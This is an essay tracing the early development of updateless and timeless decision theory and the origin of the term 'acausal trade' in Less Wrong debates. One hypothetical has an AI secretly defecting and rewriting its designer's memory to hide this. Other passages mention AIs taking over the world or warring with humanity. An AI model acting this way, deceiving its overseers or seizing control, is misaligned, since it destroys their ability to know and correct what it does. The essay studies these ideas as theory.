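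Dai's first example is a short Python program for counterfactual mugging. He swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for the $100 after heads and pays the $10,000 after tails. The AI starts with $100. After heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". After tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Each side of the coin has weight one half, and utility equals the final balance.

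| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The table assumes that Omega never errs, which gives paying an advantage of $4,950, the same as in Nesov's version. Dai's program does not specify Omega's accuracy, so the AI has to examine the prediction function and judge how reliable it is. He says only that paying must make the favourable prediction more likely by a sufficiently large margin. If *q*₁ is the chance that Omega predicts payment when S pays, and *q*₀ the chance when S refuses, paying is worth 50 + 5,000*q*₁ and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*q*₀. With these stakes, paying is better whenever *q*₁ exceeds *q*₀ by more than 0.01.

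### Doing without the update

In this calculation, the AI does not set the probability of tails to zero after seeing heads, because Dai's algorithm has no separate updating step. Some world programs never call S with the input it has received and do not depend logically on its output in any other way. The algorithm can ignore these programs because they run identically whatever S returns. A Bayesian would set their probability to zero and scale up the rest, which in ordinary cases leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The tails branch of the mugging does depend on S's output, so it stays in the calculation.

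Dai included a second example to show that his rule reproduces Bayesian reasoning where that reasoning works. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. After two reds have been drawn, three of the remaining eight balls are red, so a Bayesian says 3/8.

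Dai's agent arrives at 3/8 differently. Its answer to the history "red, red" affects its score only in orderings of the balls that begin with two reds. The next ball is red in three eighths of those orderings, so 3/8 is the best answer, because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probability equals the true frequency. The sample run Dai printed begins with the predictions 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, the same ones a Bayesian would have given.

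Dai had been moving away from the question "where am I likely to be?" for some time. *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* (2019), a collection of his old mailing-list messages, includes a thought experiment from September 2007. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. Across the ten possible outcomes, 91 of the 100 copies are in the world where the die landed on 0. Dai would still guess that it did not, because that answer supports the family in nine worlds instead of one, however many copies each world contains. He suggested that the weight of a world could simply express how much one cares about what happens there.

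### All of mathematics as the default

The list of world programs can be as long as the designer likes. Dai's third example extends it to all mathematical structures, drawing on the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Tegmark calls this collection the Level IV multiverse. An AI built for this setting would have preferences over all mathematical structures, and would try to "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it is able to reason about.

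Dai proposed this as the default setting for a general decision theory. Tegmark may be right, and an AI whose designer left some structures out could not take them into account if they turned out to be real. People might also care directly about certain mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically.

This default would be hard to implement. The mathematical intuition would have to work in every area of mathematics, and somebody would have to translate vague human wishes into exact preferences over mathematical objects, a problem Dai had already listed as unsolved for a single physical universe. But the default is convenient for trade between possible worlds because it includes the worlds in which history went differently. The agent needs no special argument for considering them, though its utility function still determines how much it cares about each one.

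### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010, Dai found a counterexample to his assumption that an agent choosing the best output for each input would end up with the best overall policy. In it, Omega has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise neither gets anything. The problem has the same structure as the vaccine example from the previous June, but this time Dai was testing his own algorithm.

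Suppose your number is 1. Under the original rule, you ask what your output implies about the other copy's. If choosing A on input 1 implies A on input 2, then by symmetry B implies B, so every option is worth nothing, even though the copies could do better. If instead A implies B and B implies A, both options appear to earn $10, so you may as well pick A. Copy 2 runs the same code, so it reasons the same way and also picks A, and neither of you gets anything. No consistent belief about how the two outputs are related leads you to the right answer.

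The repair is to put the input aside at first and compare complete mappings from inputs to outputs. There are four here.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, and since the copies have the same code, they break the tie the same way. If both settle on "A on 1, B on 2", the copy numbered 1 chooses A and the copy numbered 2 chooses B. Dai named the revised theory UDT1.1, and the original became UDT1.

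In McAllister's notation, *f* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the worlds run as *E* describes if the agent implements *f*. The revised rule computes

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

for every available mapping and finds the mapping *f*∗ with the highest total. On receiving *X*, the agent returns *f*∗(*X*). The input plays no part until that last step, and an agent that remembers *f*∗ never has to repeat the calculation.

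*Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference article on the subject, gives an example in which an agent needs to agree with itself. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays only if the agent would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent may treat the answer of its counterpart, the version of itself that sees the other side of the coin, as independent of its own. If it gives a probability of *r* to the counterpart choosing $10, then asking for $10 is worth 10*r* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *r*), so it takes the $10 whenever *r* is above 2/3. UDT1.1 compares "always $10" with "always $20" and takes the $20.

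McAllister later found a mathematical intuition with which even the original rule wins Dai's copying game. Nesov objected that McAllister had chosen the intuition to fit an answer already known to be right, whereas a general theory has to include an account of where the intuition comes from. The objection seems right to me as a matter of method, because an algorithm doesn't solve a problem if its designer has to solve it first.

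### Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory

Six days after Dai's first post, Yudkowsky published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a summary of his own theory. In its one-sentence version, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, including the output of every other instance and simulation of that computation.

Yudkowsky motivated this with two calculators, both set to multiply 123 by 456, one sent to Mars and the other to Venus. You have inspected both completely but have not done the multiplication yourself. If you then learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows. The usual rules for causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, do not allow this inference. Under those rules, if neither of two events causes the other and you know everything about their common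 causes, learning about one should not change what you expect of the other. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs an extra node for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both calculators.

A decision is also the result of a computation, so it gets its own node. For each possible action, a timeless agent cuts this node off from its causes, sets it to the action, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest of the universe as the agent knows it. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction is downstream of the node, so the agent takes one box. The lesion in Skyrms's breakfast case is not downstream, so the agent eats the eggs. Yudkowsky and others had been looking for a theory that gave both answers.

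The theory also handles Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict you well will take you to the city only if you will pay $100 on arrival. Once you are safe, paying gains you nothing, so followers of both causal and evidential decision theory would refuse, and the driver leaves them behind. As Yudkowsky explained in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a timeless agent standing in the city reasons that if it had decided not to pay, it would still be in the desert. Because its rescue depends on its decision, it recalculates whether it was rescued even though it already knows that it was.

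The coin in counterfactual mugging is different because the agent's decisions don't affect how it lands. A timeless agent therefore holds the result fixed, and given that result, it has nothing to gain by paying.

| | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's Hitchhiker, once in the city | Counterfactual mugging, after losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Takes both boxes | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Evidential** | Takes one box | Refuses | Refuses |
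| **Timeless** | Takes one box | Pays | Refuses |
| **Updateless** | Takes one box | Pays | Pays |

Yudkowsky conceded that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his theory's open problems, but found their approach "even stranger" than his own. As he read it, an updateless agent ignores every fact except which input it has received. It counts copies of itself that Omega imagines in universes where the third decimal digit of pi is 3, although the digit is 1. An agent must count these copies if it is to pay when a digit of pi replaces the coin toss.

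The theories also differ in how they work out consequences. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai's approach resembles evidential decision theory. The agent supposes that it returns a certain output and asks what is then likely. Yudkowsky preferred to cut the decision off from its causes, because reasoning from suppositions can mislead an agent. For example, action 6 might be worth 6 and action 7 worth 7. An agent that knows it always picks the best action might reason that if it picked 6, then 6 must be worth at least 7. Cutting the decision off from its causes blocks that inference. Dai's formulation has no such device, so it relies on the mathematical intuition alone to avoid the mistake.

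### Uncertainty about what follows from what

In both theories, an agent needs a way to be uncertain about logical facts. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that is logically certain, including what a given program returns on a given input. If S in fact returns Y, then "S returns Z" is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. But an agent that has not finished deciding must reason sensibly about both possibilities.

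Dai doubted that his colleagues appreciated how hard this was. He pointed out that nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a simple mathematical statement such as P = NP, let alone how to measure the correlation between two agents whose programs are neither identical nor easily proved equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that people reason under this kind of uncertainty all the time, apparently with good results, but he agreed that he had no formal theory of it. He had only attached a few simple logical inferences to causal graphs. According to the current version of LessWrong's reference article, nobody has yet properly formalized logical uncertainty.

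A better mathematical intuition can make an agent worse off. In an example that Dai raised in August 2009 and restated in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, two updateless agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ computing steps to decide, and agent B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of its options, B is likely to simulate A to the end. B then knows A's move for certain and no longer sees any connection between that move and its own, so it defects. A can foresee this and defects too. The revision of February 2010 does not help, because B defects as a result of what it learns about A during the calculation, not because of its input.

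In April 2010 Dai gave a version with a single agent. Omega simulates you for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation reaches that answer in time. You have 10²⁰⁰ steps to decide. The result depends on both what you decide and how long you take, but UDT1 and UDT1.1 compare only outputs or mappings. In January 2011 he sketched UDT2, in which an agent chooses what program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. He was still not very happy with it when he reposted it in 2019.

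### What a trader could use

Dai's formalism makes precise much of what he and Nesov had discussed in June. In Nesov's fork, agent A exists in one possible world and agent B in the other. If both worlds are on A's list of programs, A can have preferences about B's world just as it does about its own. If B's decision depends logically on A's, A's choice has consequences in B's world, even though no signal passes between the worlds.

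The condition for a trade then takes the same form as the condition for paying Omega. Each agent can make 10 units of what it values itself or 30 of what the other values. Let *q*₁ be the chance that B works for A if A works for B, and *q*₀ the chance that B works for A if A works for itself. Before the fork, A values working for B at 15*q*₁ and working for itself at 5 + 15*q*₀, so it should work for B only if *q*₁ exceeds *q*₀ by more than a third. In the mugging, a margin of one hundredth was enough, and the problem stipulated a predictor who guaranteed it. Here the mathematical intuition has to estimate the margin from whatever A can infer about B, and Dai's formalism contains no method for this.

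An agent that chooses by policy will also reliably do its part after the other side has acted, and carry out its threats, if the policy was worth having. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under causal decision theory, Alice lets it go, because carrying out the threat now would only make her worse off. An updateless Alice carries it out, provided that Bob was unlikely enough to steal from someone who would.

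The formalism also doesn't specify how traders should divide their gains. The revised rule solves the copying game because both copies have the same program and the same preferences, so they find the same mapping best. Agents with different aims would rank the mappings differently. In February 2010, Dai concluded from his own correction that if logical correlation was not always enough for an agent to coordinate with its own copy, it might never be enough to produce a "good and fair" outcome among strangers. He suggested instead specifying a fair way to merge preferences first, then working out how to get agents to join.

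## August 2009: would AIs that never meet cooperate?

In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai and Yudkowsky argued at length about how much one stranger's decision to cooperate could make another's more likely. Their test case was a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two AIs that cannot check each other's programs. The AIs share a world, which makes this an easier case than trade between possible worlds.

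Timeless decision theory was still unpublished, so for part of the argument Dai was guessing at the theory he was criticising. One reader complained that people were referring to it as though it were something real. Dai asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, and his question prompted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky replied that he had been saving the idea for a PhD thesis or another publication, and that he used the underlying problem to test would-be AI researchers.

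### Two designers and a hidden program

Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs first face single-player problems such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then play one Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer receives their AI's total score. Do the AIs cooperate in the last game?

Dai did not think it irrational for two people to defect in a one-shot dilemma. If the designers would defect themselves, they should also want their AIs to defect, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise timeless or updateless program. But he thought exceptions were a bad sign, because a good decision theory shouldn't need them.

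Yudkowsky asked what was wrong with the two AIs cooperating "and everyone living happily ever after". Dai said he would like that too, but in his scenario the people are the real players and the AIs only carry out their strategies. If somebody invented a way to prove which program an AI runs, the AIs might well cooperate. Without such proof, each AI can rely only on the expectation that good designers will converge on the same decision theory, and Dai did not think this was enough.

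### Doing what the creator would have chosen

To avoid exceptions, Dai proposed a rule under which an AI does what its creator would want. With enough time and computing power, the creator could write a lookup table with the best output for every input the AI might receive. The AI doesn't have this table, but on each input it tries to work out what the entry would be. Dai called this exceptionless decision theory, or XDT.

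A creator who writes the table before Omega tosses any coin will want the AI to pay in counterfactual mugging and to defect in the final game if the opponent cannot see the AI's program. The AI then does both without a special case.

The table's contents depend on how the creator makes decisions. Dai conjectured that an exceptionless AI with a timeless creator is equivalent to a timeless AI. If the creator follows causal decision theory, the AI takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects in the one-shot dilemma. A commenter tested this with a mugging in which Omega makes its prediction before the creator starts writing the program. A causal creator reasons that nothing in the program can change a prediction already made, so the table has the AI refuse to pay. Dai agreed that this AI would not pay. Yudkowsky's AI has the same limitation, because at 7 a.m. it fixes its behaviour only towards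 predictors who examine it after that time.

One reader called the proposal "pass the buck" decision theory. Another objected that an AI's creator runs on a brain, not on a decision theory. Dai answered that one AI can create another, and that a program could approximate a human creator with a selection of decision theories, beliefs and utility functions. He added that he was exploring the idea's implications and was not claiming it was good AI design.

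Yudkowsky thought the words "would want" hid all the complexity. He asked how a lookup table could express a strategy of cooperating if and only if the opponent cooperates if and only if you do. Somebody has to model the opponent to fill in that entry, and Yudkowsky asked whether the AI would use its own knowledge or only the programmer's. Dai said the AI would do the modelling, starting from the beliefs and memories the programmer had when writing the code, but then noted that he still needed to think his reply through.

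Dai also argued that if nobody can tell an exceptionless AI from a timeless one, the exceptionless AI can't do worse than the timeless one in the same world, because others will treat both alike. He added that a world full of exceptionless AIs would do worse than a world full of timeless ones. The two claims are compatible, and much of the argument with Yudkowsky was about which one a designer should act on.

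### Dai's case for defecting against aliens

Dai set out his reasoning in eleven steps, beginning with the claim that evolution could not have produced timeless reasoners. Until a few years earlier, he reasoned, almost everyone on Earth had used a decision rule that defects in a one-shot dilemma. Some people might switch after learning about timeless decision theory, if human brains are flexible enough to run it. Dai thought it unlikely that nearly all AI designers would switch, though he treated the number as an empirical question. Those who switched would build timeless AIs, and the rest would build AIs that are not timeless.

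If a timeless AI cannot tell which kind of AI it is facing, it has to estimate the proportion of each kind, and it should cooperate only when the gain from mutual cooperation outweighs the risk of being exploited. AIs of the other kind will do better than timeless ones, but timeless AIs limit their losses by not cooperating when the risk gets too high.

A human-built AI faces the same problem with an AI from another planet, but has less information. If it knows nothing about the alien AI's creator, it has to estimate what fraction of all AI builders in the universe are timeless reasoners. Dai saw no reason for evolution to produce such reasoners, or to produce creatures that would adopt the theory once they discovered it. He therefore thought the fraction was probably low and concluded that the human-built AI would probably defect.

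Whether timeless AIs do better by cooperating depends on how common they are. Suppose the payoffs are those of the first Prisoner's Dilemma above (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Suppose also that a share *s* of all AIs are timeless and always make the same move as one another, while the rest always defect. Every AI knows *s*, meets opponents at random, cannot tell the two kinds apart and cares only about its own score. If the timeless AIs cooperate, each gets 3*s* + 0 × (1 − *s*) = 3*s* on average. If they defect, everybody gets 1. The timeless AIs therefore do better by cooperating when *s* is above 1/3.

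| Share of AIs that are timeless | What timeless AIs do | Average score, timeless AI | Average score, defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cooperate | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| 60% | Cooperate | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| 40% | Cooperate | 1.20 | 2.60 |
| 30% | Defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If cooperating with a defector loses 7 points instead of earning nothing, cooperation is worth 3*s* − 7(1 − *s*), and *s* has to exceed 80%. Dai pointed out that the threshold rises further if defectors can use their gains to reproduce or gather resources. It must then be close to 100%, because a single defector could start a chain reaction that leaves defectors owning everything.

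Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He agreed with steps three to nine, which run from some people switching theories to defectors doing better than timeless AIs. He also agreed that evolution had not produced timeless reasoning. He thought the theory was too elegant for that, and evolution responds to events that happen many times, whereas true one-shot dilemmas are rare by definition. Evolution did give people a sense of honour, which sometimes holds when nobody is looking. Yudkowsky did not want to copy it into an AI, because an honourable AI would cooperate with a stranger whether or not the stranger cooperated, and a timeless opponent would exploit this.

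### Guessing a stranger's program

Yudkowsky thought Dai had misunderstood what timeless decision theory does. "It's not for cooperating", he wrote. A timeless agent estimates how likely the other side is to cooperate, given that an agent like itself, with the same information, cooperates. It cooperates only if doing so makes the other side's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the stakes.

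Let *q*₁ be the chance that the other AI cooperates if yours does, and *q*₀ the chance that it cooperates if yours defects. With the original payoffs, cooperating is worth 3*q*₁ and defecting is worth 5*q*₀ + (1 − *q*₀) = 1 + 4*q*₀. If *q*₀ is 20%, cooperating is better only if *q*₁ is above 60%. If *q*₀ is 50% or more, cooperating is never better. A timeless AI can do this calculation, so its designer does not need to add an exception for strangers who would exploit it.

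The question is then what the two probabilities are. Dai said that the designers' decisions were logically independent, so each would do better by making their own AI defect. Yudkowsky called this self-contradictory because Dai had applied one argument to all the players and concluded that they would all defect. That argument, he said, could work only if their decisions were related. He considered the decisions physically independent but logically "extremely dependent."

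Dai answered that in his scenario the AIs cannot know or guess each other's source code. He asked what evidence two AIs from different planets could have about each other's programs when they met in space, and what would stop either of them from faking that evidence. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was guessing their source code every time he argued that they would defect. Dai seemed to think of modelling another agent as a formal procedure that involves inspecting its code closely, whereas Yudkowsky counted even an ordinary prediction about how strangers will reason as a model of their programs.

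Yudkowsky illustrated this with deals between distant species. If we saw three such encounters and both sides cooperated each time, he said, Dai would expect cooperation in the fourth. If both sides defected in all three, Yudkowsky would admit he had been wrong. Either way, we would expect the species to behave alike even though their physical origins are unconnected. He attributed this to their performing similar computations, just as civilisations in separate galaxies that each factorise 123,456 would all get 2⁶ × 3 × 643 without communicating.

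This is a good argument that strangers' decisions can be correlated, but it does not show how much anyone's decision depends on yours. Factorising a number has one right answer, whereas the right move against a stranger was the point in dispute. Most designers might also predictably defect because they all follow a rule they learned long ago. Their choice would then be the same whatever you decided, so *q*₁ would equal *q*₀. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this, saying that if most agents cooperate or defect for unrelated reasons, the correlations are small and the rare timeless agents will correctly defect.

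The two also disagreed about whether other kinds of AI would convert themselves to timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky expected many of them to do so. Dai replied that an AI that always defects has no reason to convert unless it can give trustworthy evidence that it has done so. Without that evidence, others will treat it the same as before, and it will only lose points by cooperating. Yudkowsky objected that Dai was holding the other player's move fixed, which is like holding the contents of the boxes fixed in Newcomb's problem. Dai thought this objection assumed that the AI already reasoned timelessly.

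Yudkowsky agreed that a purely causal AI would never fully convert to timeless reasoning. But he did not think people were purely causal reasoners, since they feel at least some impulse to take one box if the prize is large enough. A human designer could therefore start from timeless intuitions instead of waiting for a causal AI to reach them.

### Clever players and private rounds

Yudkowsky also told Dai to retract an older essay, "Smart Losers", about how intelligence evolved. In its scenario, clever players can predict which rounds of a game nobody else will observe, and they defect in those. Others learn to expect this, so being known as clever becomes a disadvantage. Yudkowsky wrote that "Smart agents win", arguing that clever players would foresee this reaction and cooperate in unobserved rounds too, as long as the others could predict how clever players think.

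Dai refused to retract it. He said that for most of evolutionary history, many players could not simulate a cleverer one. Their behaviour in a private round could not depend on what the clever player decided there, so the clever player lost nothing by defecting. A population of clever cooperators would also be unstable, because a mutant who defected in private would do better than the rest.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution is a poor test of the theory because organisms do not simulate each other. But he thought Dai was running a small simulation in his head when he concluded that clever players should defect. He accepted that clever players can still lose if the others cannot simulate them, wrongly expect them to defect, and always know who they are. Acausal trade therefore requires both sides to be able to predict each other, because if the other side cannot work out what you will do,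 its decision cannot depend on yours.

### The man with the lesion and the secret defector

Another commenter thought that two good designers must be connected because they are in identical positions: each wants to do whatever wins, and only one choice wins. Dai tried to show that this leads to an absurd result. He imagined that cooperating is the winning move, and that one designer has a brain lesion that makes him defect unconsciously but leaves his skill at building AIs intact. That designer would take everyone else's money, or his AI would take over the world.

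The reply was that this man just got lucky. Nobody can copy his luck on purpose, because giving yourself the lesion would be a decision to defect. Yudkowsky added that the lesion has to be rare and unpredictable. If people can predict it, timeless AIs will defect against the man, and if enough designers build defectors for any reason, timeless AIs will stop cooperating even with each other.

By then Cousin_it had complained that the problem would not stay solved after a hundred comments, and said this was why people should formalize things. Dai sketched a formal version with three kinds of species. In the first, everybody finds Yudkowsky's view obvious and builds timeless AIs. In the second, everybody finds Dai's view obvious and builds exceptionless AIs. In the third, which includes humans, people disagree, and a few have no strong intuition or prefer to decide by a formal method. Dai put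 Less Wrong readers among these few.

If the group is small, its choice has almost no effect on how other timeless AIs behave. They can predict what its members will build but cannot tell which AIs those members built. Dai therefore expected the group to do better with defectors. But he soon noticed that intuitions also come from computations in the brain, which might resemble the group's explicit reasoning. The group's decision could then be linked to those of many more people than he had counted. He wondered whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation. Since nobody knew the proportions, he suggested that designers program an AI to estimate them and decide for itself what to become. Yudkowsky had also said that the AIs should calculate the proportions, so the two largely agreed about what to do in practice.

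Dai made a last attempt to settle the matter in words by replacing the lesion with a deliberate choice. He asked readers to suppose that Yudkowsky is right and persuades everyone except one designer, who is too stupid to see it. This designer pretends to agree but builds an AI that is timeless except that it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI then erases the last evidence of this by altering his brain so that he believes he built an ordinary timeless AI, and it goes on to beat all the others. Dai asked why he should change his mind instead of being that designer. He thought such a person was bound to exist and, if smart agents win, must be the smart one.

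Yudkowsky's answer to the lesion limits this, because erasing the evidence about one designer does not stop other AIs from estimating how common secret defectors are in general. In the table above, a defector's average score falls from 4.96 to 1 as timeless AIs become rarer. But at every share where timeless AIs still cooperate, the defector scores 1 + *s* more than they do. A designer who expects never to be found out could still be deterred by the belief that others are reasoning as he is and will make the same choice, since he would then have to compare a timeless AI's score with the 1 point that everybody gets when all defect. Dai did not believe the stubborn designer was linked to the others in this way, but Yudkowsky thought people in general were linked more closely than Dai realised.

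### How little knowledge is enough?

Nesov took a position closer to Yudkowsky's. He said that if you know anything about another player, even just that it exists, there is already some logical dependence between you. He did not know how to use such a "minuscule amount of dependence", but he saw no difference in principle between this case and one in which the players know each other very well.

On this view, trade between strangers is a matter of degree, but a weak dependence would seldom be enough for cooperation. With the payoffs used here, *q*₁ has to exceed *q*₀ by more than (1 + *q*₀)/3, which is never less than a third. A weak dependence could matter only where the sacrifice is very small compared with the possible gain, as in counterfactual mugging.

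Nesov also doubted that two timeless agents would always cooperate, even if each knew what the other was. He pointed out that players can randomize. If Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 defects 20% of the time, Player 1 gets 2.4 points on average and Player 2 gets 3.4. Player 1 would prefer the 3 points from mutual cooperation, but 2.4 is much better than the 1 point from mutual defection, and no other outcome is better for both players. Player 1 gains from such a deal as long as Player 2 defects less than two thirds of the time. The players have to settle on one of these outcomes. Nesov had no solution to this bargaining problem, and he saw no good reason to expect them to settle on pure cooperation.

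### Lives on one side, paperclips on the other

Dai returned to the subject of aliens, imagining a human-built AI that meets a paperclip maximizer designed by a long-lost alien race. Neither can prove its source code to the other. He asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't program the human AI to defect. Yudkowsky said he would not have to, because a simple timeless agent would decide by itself to defect in any situation where he ought to make it defect. He said the theory had "that much meta-power in it, at least", although there were other problems he still could not handle.

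A commenter asked, "How much power, exactly?" Consider any one-shot game between two players in different positions, where one side's payoffs are in human lives, the other's are in paperclips, and neither can compensate the other afterwards. If both know that they run identical implementations of timeless decision theory, how do you calculate which outcome they play?

Nobody in the discussion gave a method. In the ordinary dilemma, two identical programs in mirror-image positions make the same move, so they only have to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. When the positions differ, the same program may make different moves in each, and both sides may prefer several outcomes to mutual defection. For example, one deal might save 8 million lives and produce 2 billion paperclips, while another saves 3 million lives and produces 6 billion paperclips. If both sides get nothing without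 a deal, either deal is better for both, but the human AI prefers the first and the paperclip maximizer the second. Adding up the benefits would require an exchange rate between lives and paperclips, and the two sides have no common scale for setting one.

In June, Nesov had suggested that an agent's bargaining power depends on how likely it was to exist. This might help to weight agents in different possible worlds, but it is little help with two agents who both exist and have already met. Another Less Wrong post, *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix*, also considers a dilemma with unequal payoffs against an alien. The player learns some details of the alien's decision algorithm, and the alien learns about as much in return. The post doesn't specify that algorithm, and the task is to find a method that does best over all the possibilities. It focuses on AIs capable of superrationality,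 on the grounds that the game is trivial against anyone else.

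## June 2010: the name appears and the standard example takes shape

Dai and Nesov had no settled name for trade between possible worlds when they discussed it in 2009. The name "acausal trade" appears a year later in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), a Less Wrong page for topics that had no post of their own. The commenters were arguing about how bad it would be if a powerful AI gave human values very little weight.

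A user called multifoliaterose had begun by doubting that Less Wrong and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organisation, were as important as some members thought. The user also thought people would probably build something between a paperclip maximizer and a Friendly AI. Nesov replied that human values are too complex for an AI to end up with them by luck. He thought that even an AI that came close might leave a future that was worthless to us, and that the loss would be astronomical.

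### What one percent of the universe is worth

Carl Shulman, who wrote on the forum about risks from AI, pointed out that this conclusion depends on how value grows with resources. If each extra galaxy matters less to people than the one before, a small share of the universe may give them most of what they want. He asked whether getting 100% of the light cone, the region a civilisation starting here could ever reach, is a hundred times better than getting 1%.

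Shulman suggested two ways in which humanity might get a small slice from an AI that did not share its values. People might negotiate terms of surrender, if the AI could make credible promises. Or they might serve as "acausal bargaining chips" with civilisations elsewhere in the universe. In the second case the trade would be between the AI and distant civilisations that care about humans. The AI would spare humans, and those civilisations would do something for it in return.

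A commenter who appears to be Dai replied that 100% probably is a hundred times better, because a Friendly AI with more of the universe has more to trade with Unfriendly AIs in other possible worlds. The commenter added that diminishing value should not apply across possible worlds, since that would grossly violate expected utility maximization. Under expected utility maximization, a gain in one world normally counts in full however well things go in the others.

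As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first 1% of any world is worth 10 points to us, with smaller shares worth proportionally less, and the other 99% together is worth another 10. Without trade, all of our world is worth 20 points and 1% of it is worth 10, so controlling all of it is only twice as good as controlling 1%. Now add 99 other worlds, each as probable as ours, whose AIs would each swap 1% of their world for 1% of ours. A Friendly AI that controls our whole world can keep 1% and swap the rest. This gives us 1% of each of 100 worlds, worth 1,000 points in total. If we control only 1% of our world, we still get 10 points.

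The claim about diminishing value is less secure than it sounds. Dai's own decision theory lets an agent care less about saving a species in a second world than in the first, and some readers had such preferences. In the comments on *Shock Level 5*, a post about infinite universes online by late May 2010, one reader would give far more to save the last fifty pandas than to save fifty out of 100,000, and thought saving the last eight billion humans was more important than saving eight billion out of infinity. For someone with these preferences, a slice of each of 100 worlds is worth much less than 100 times a slice of one.

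The reply to Shulman also suggested that some possible worlds may have far more resources than ours, perhaps because their physics allows kinds of computation that ours does not. An AI there might trade a small share of its world for a large share of ours, and we might eventually get most of what we value from such trades.

Nesov found this interesting and developed it. He suggested thinking of a Friendly AI as a buyer that uses its control over its own world to get as much value as it can, wherever value takes the fewest resources to produce. Most of that value might then come from worlds that contain no Friendly AI. He also thought that strong agents in other possible worlds were nothing to fear, because they could not take the atoms in ours and would only make the whole collection of worlds richer, giving a Friendly AI more to buy. Another user, Will Newsome, joked that the economist Robin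 Hanson would be pleased to find that economics was the fundamental law of the "entire ensemble universe".

### The earliest known uses of the name

In another branch of the discussion, Shulman listed reasons an AI might give human preferences some weight even if nobody had built it to: "bargaining with transparency, acausal trade, altruistic brain emulations, etc". Two comments later he reminded Nesov that he had "specifically mentioned acausal trade, a la Rolf Nelson's AI-deterrence scheme".

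These comments probably date from the second half of June. One user in the thread linked to a 16 June version of a CNN page, and people were commenting in the next open thread by 28 June.

Nobody seems to have recorded who coined the name. Shulman's is the earliest written use found so far, but he did not define the term and Nesov did not ask what it meant, so they may both have known it from conversation or older comments.

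The adjective "acausal" is older than the name "acausal trade". LessWrong's reference article *Acausal trade* credits Drescher with an ethical system called "acausal subjunctive morality". A commenter on *Shock Level 5* suggested that someone may be simulating us for "acausal game theoretic reasons", and another comment there mentions an "updateless game-theoretical compromise". Both of the commenters' phrases describe something close to trade without using the word.

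Dai's phrase from June 2009, "global trade", emphasises scale, since he had in mind one deal among all sufficiently reflective agents in all possible worlds. In a follow-up comment, probably written in late June 2010, Nesov called an Unfriendly AI a "counterfactual trading partner" for a Friendly AI. That phrase fits a deal between two agents, but only if one of them does not exist. Shulman's term doesn't specify how many agents take part or whether they all exist, so it covers both of the examples he mentioned, an AI that might have been built on Earth and real aliens too far away to contact.

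His own example does not quite fit the name, because the rogue AI in Nelson's scheme behaves well for a causal reason, the risk that it is in a simulation. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) describes deterrence as a possible "last line of defense" and lists ways it could fail, for example if the AI's logic departs from ideal Bayesian reasoning.

### A Friendly AI in Omega's place

Nesov had at first denied that bargaining could help humanity against an AI that had already won. He thought of trade as an exchange of control, in which each side changes how it uses what it controls but not what it wants. If an AI is about to use your atoms for something else, you control nothing and have nothing to offer. He expected a single agent to end up with all the control. Human values would then count only if that agent's preferences gave them weight, and he saw no reason to expect this unless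 someone had designed the AI that way.

Shulman answered first that control might not be all or nothing. An AI that expected to win a war against humanity with 90% probability might prefer to divide the universe 9 to 1, if the two sides could quickly build agents to enforce the agreement. Second, acausal trade needs control only in some of the possibilities the AI considers. People may be powerless in the world where the Unfriendly AI wins, while a Friendly AI acts for them in a world where the Unfriendly AI loses. Shulman added that the other party need not come from Earth, since benevolent aliens might model the AI's algorithm and respond well if it is the kind that spares people.

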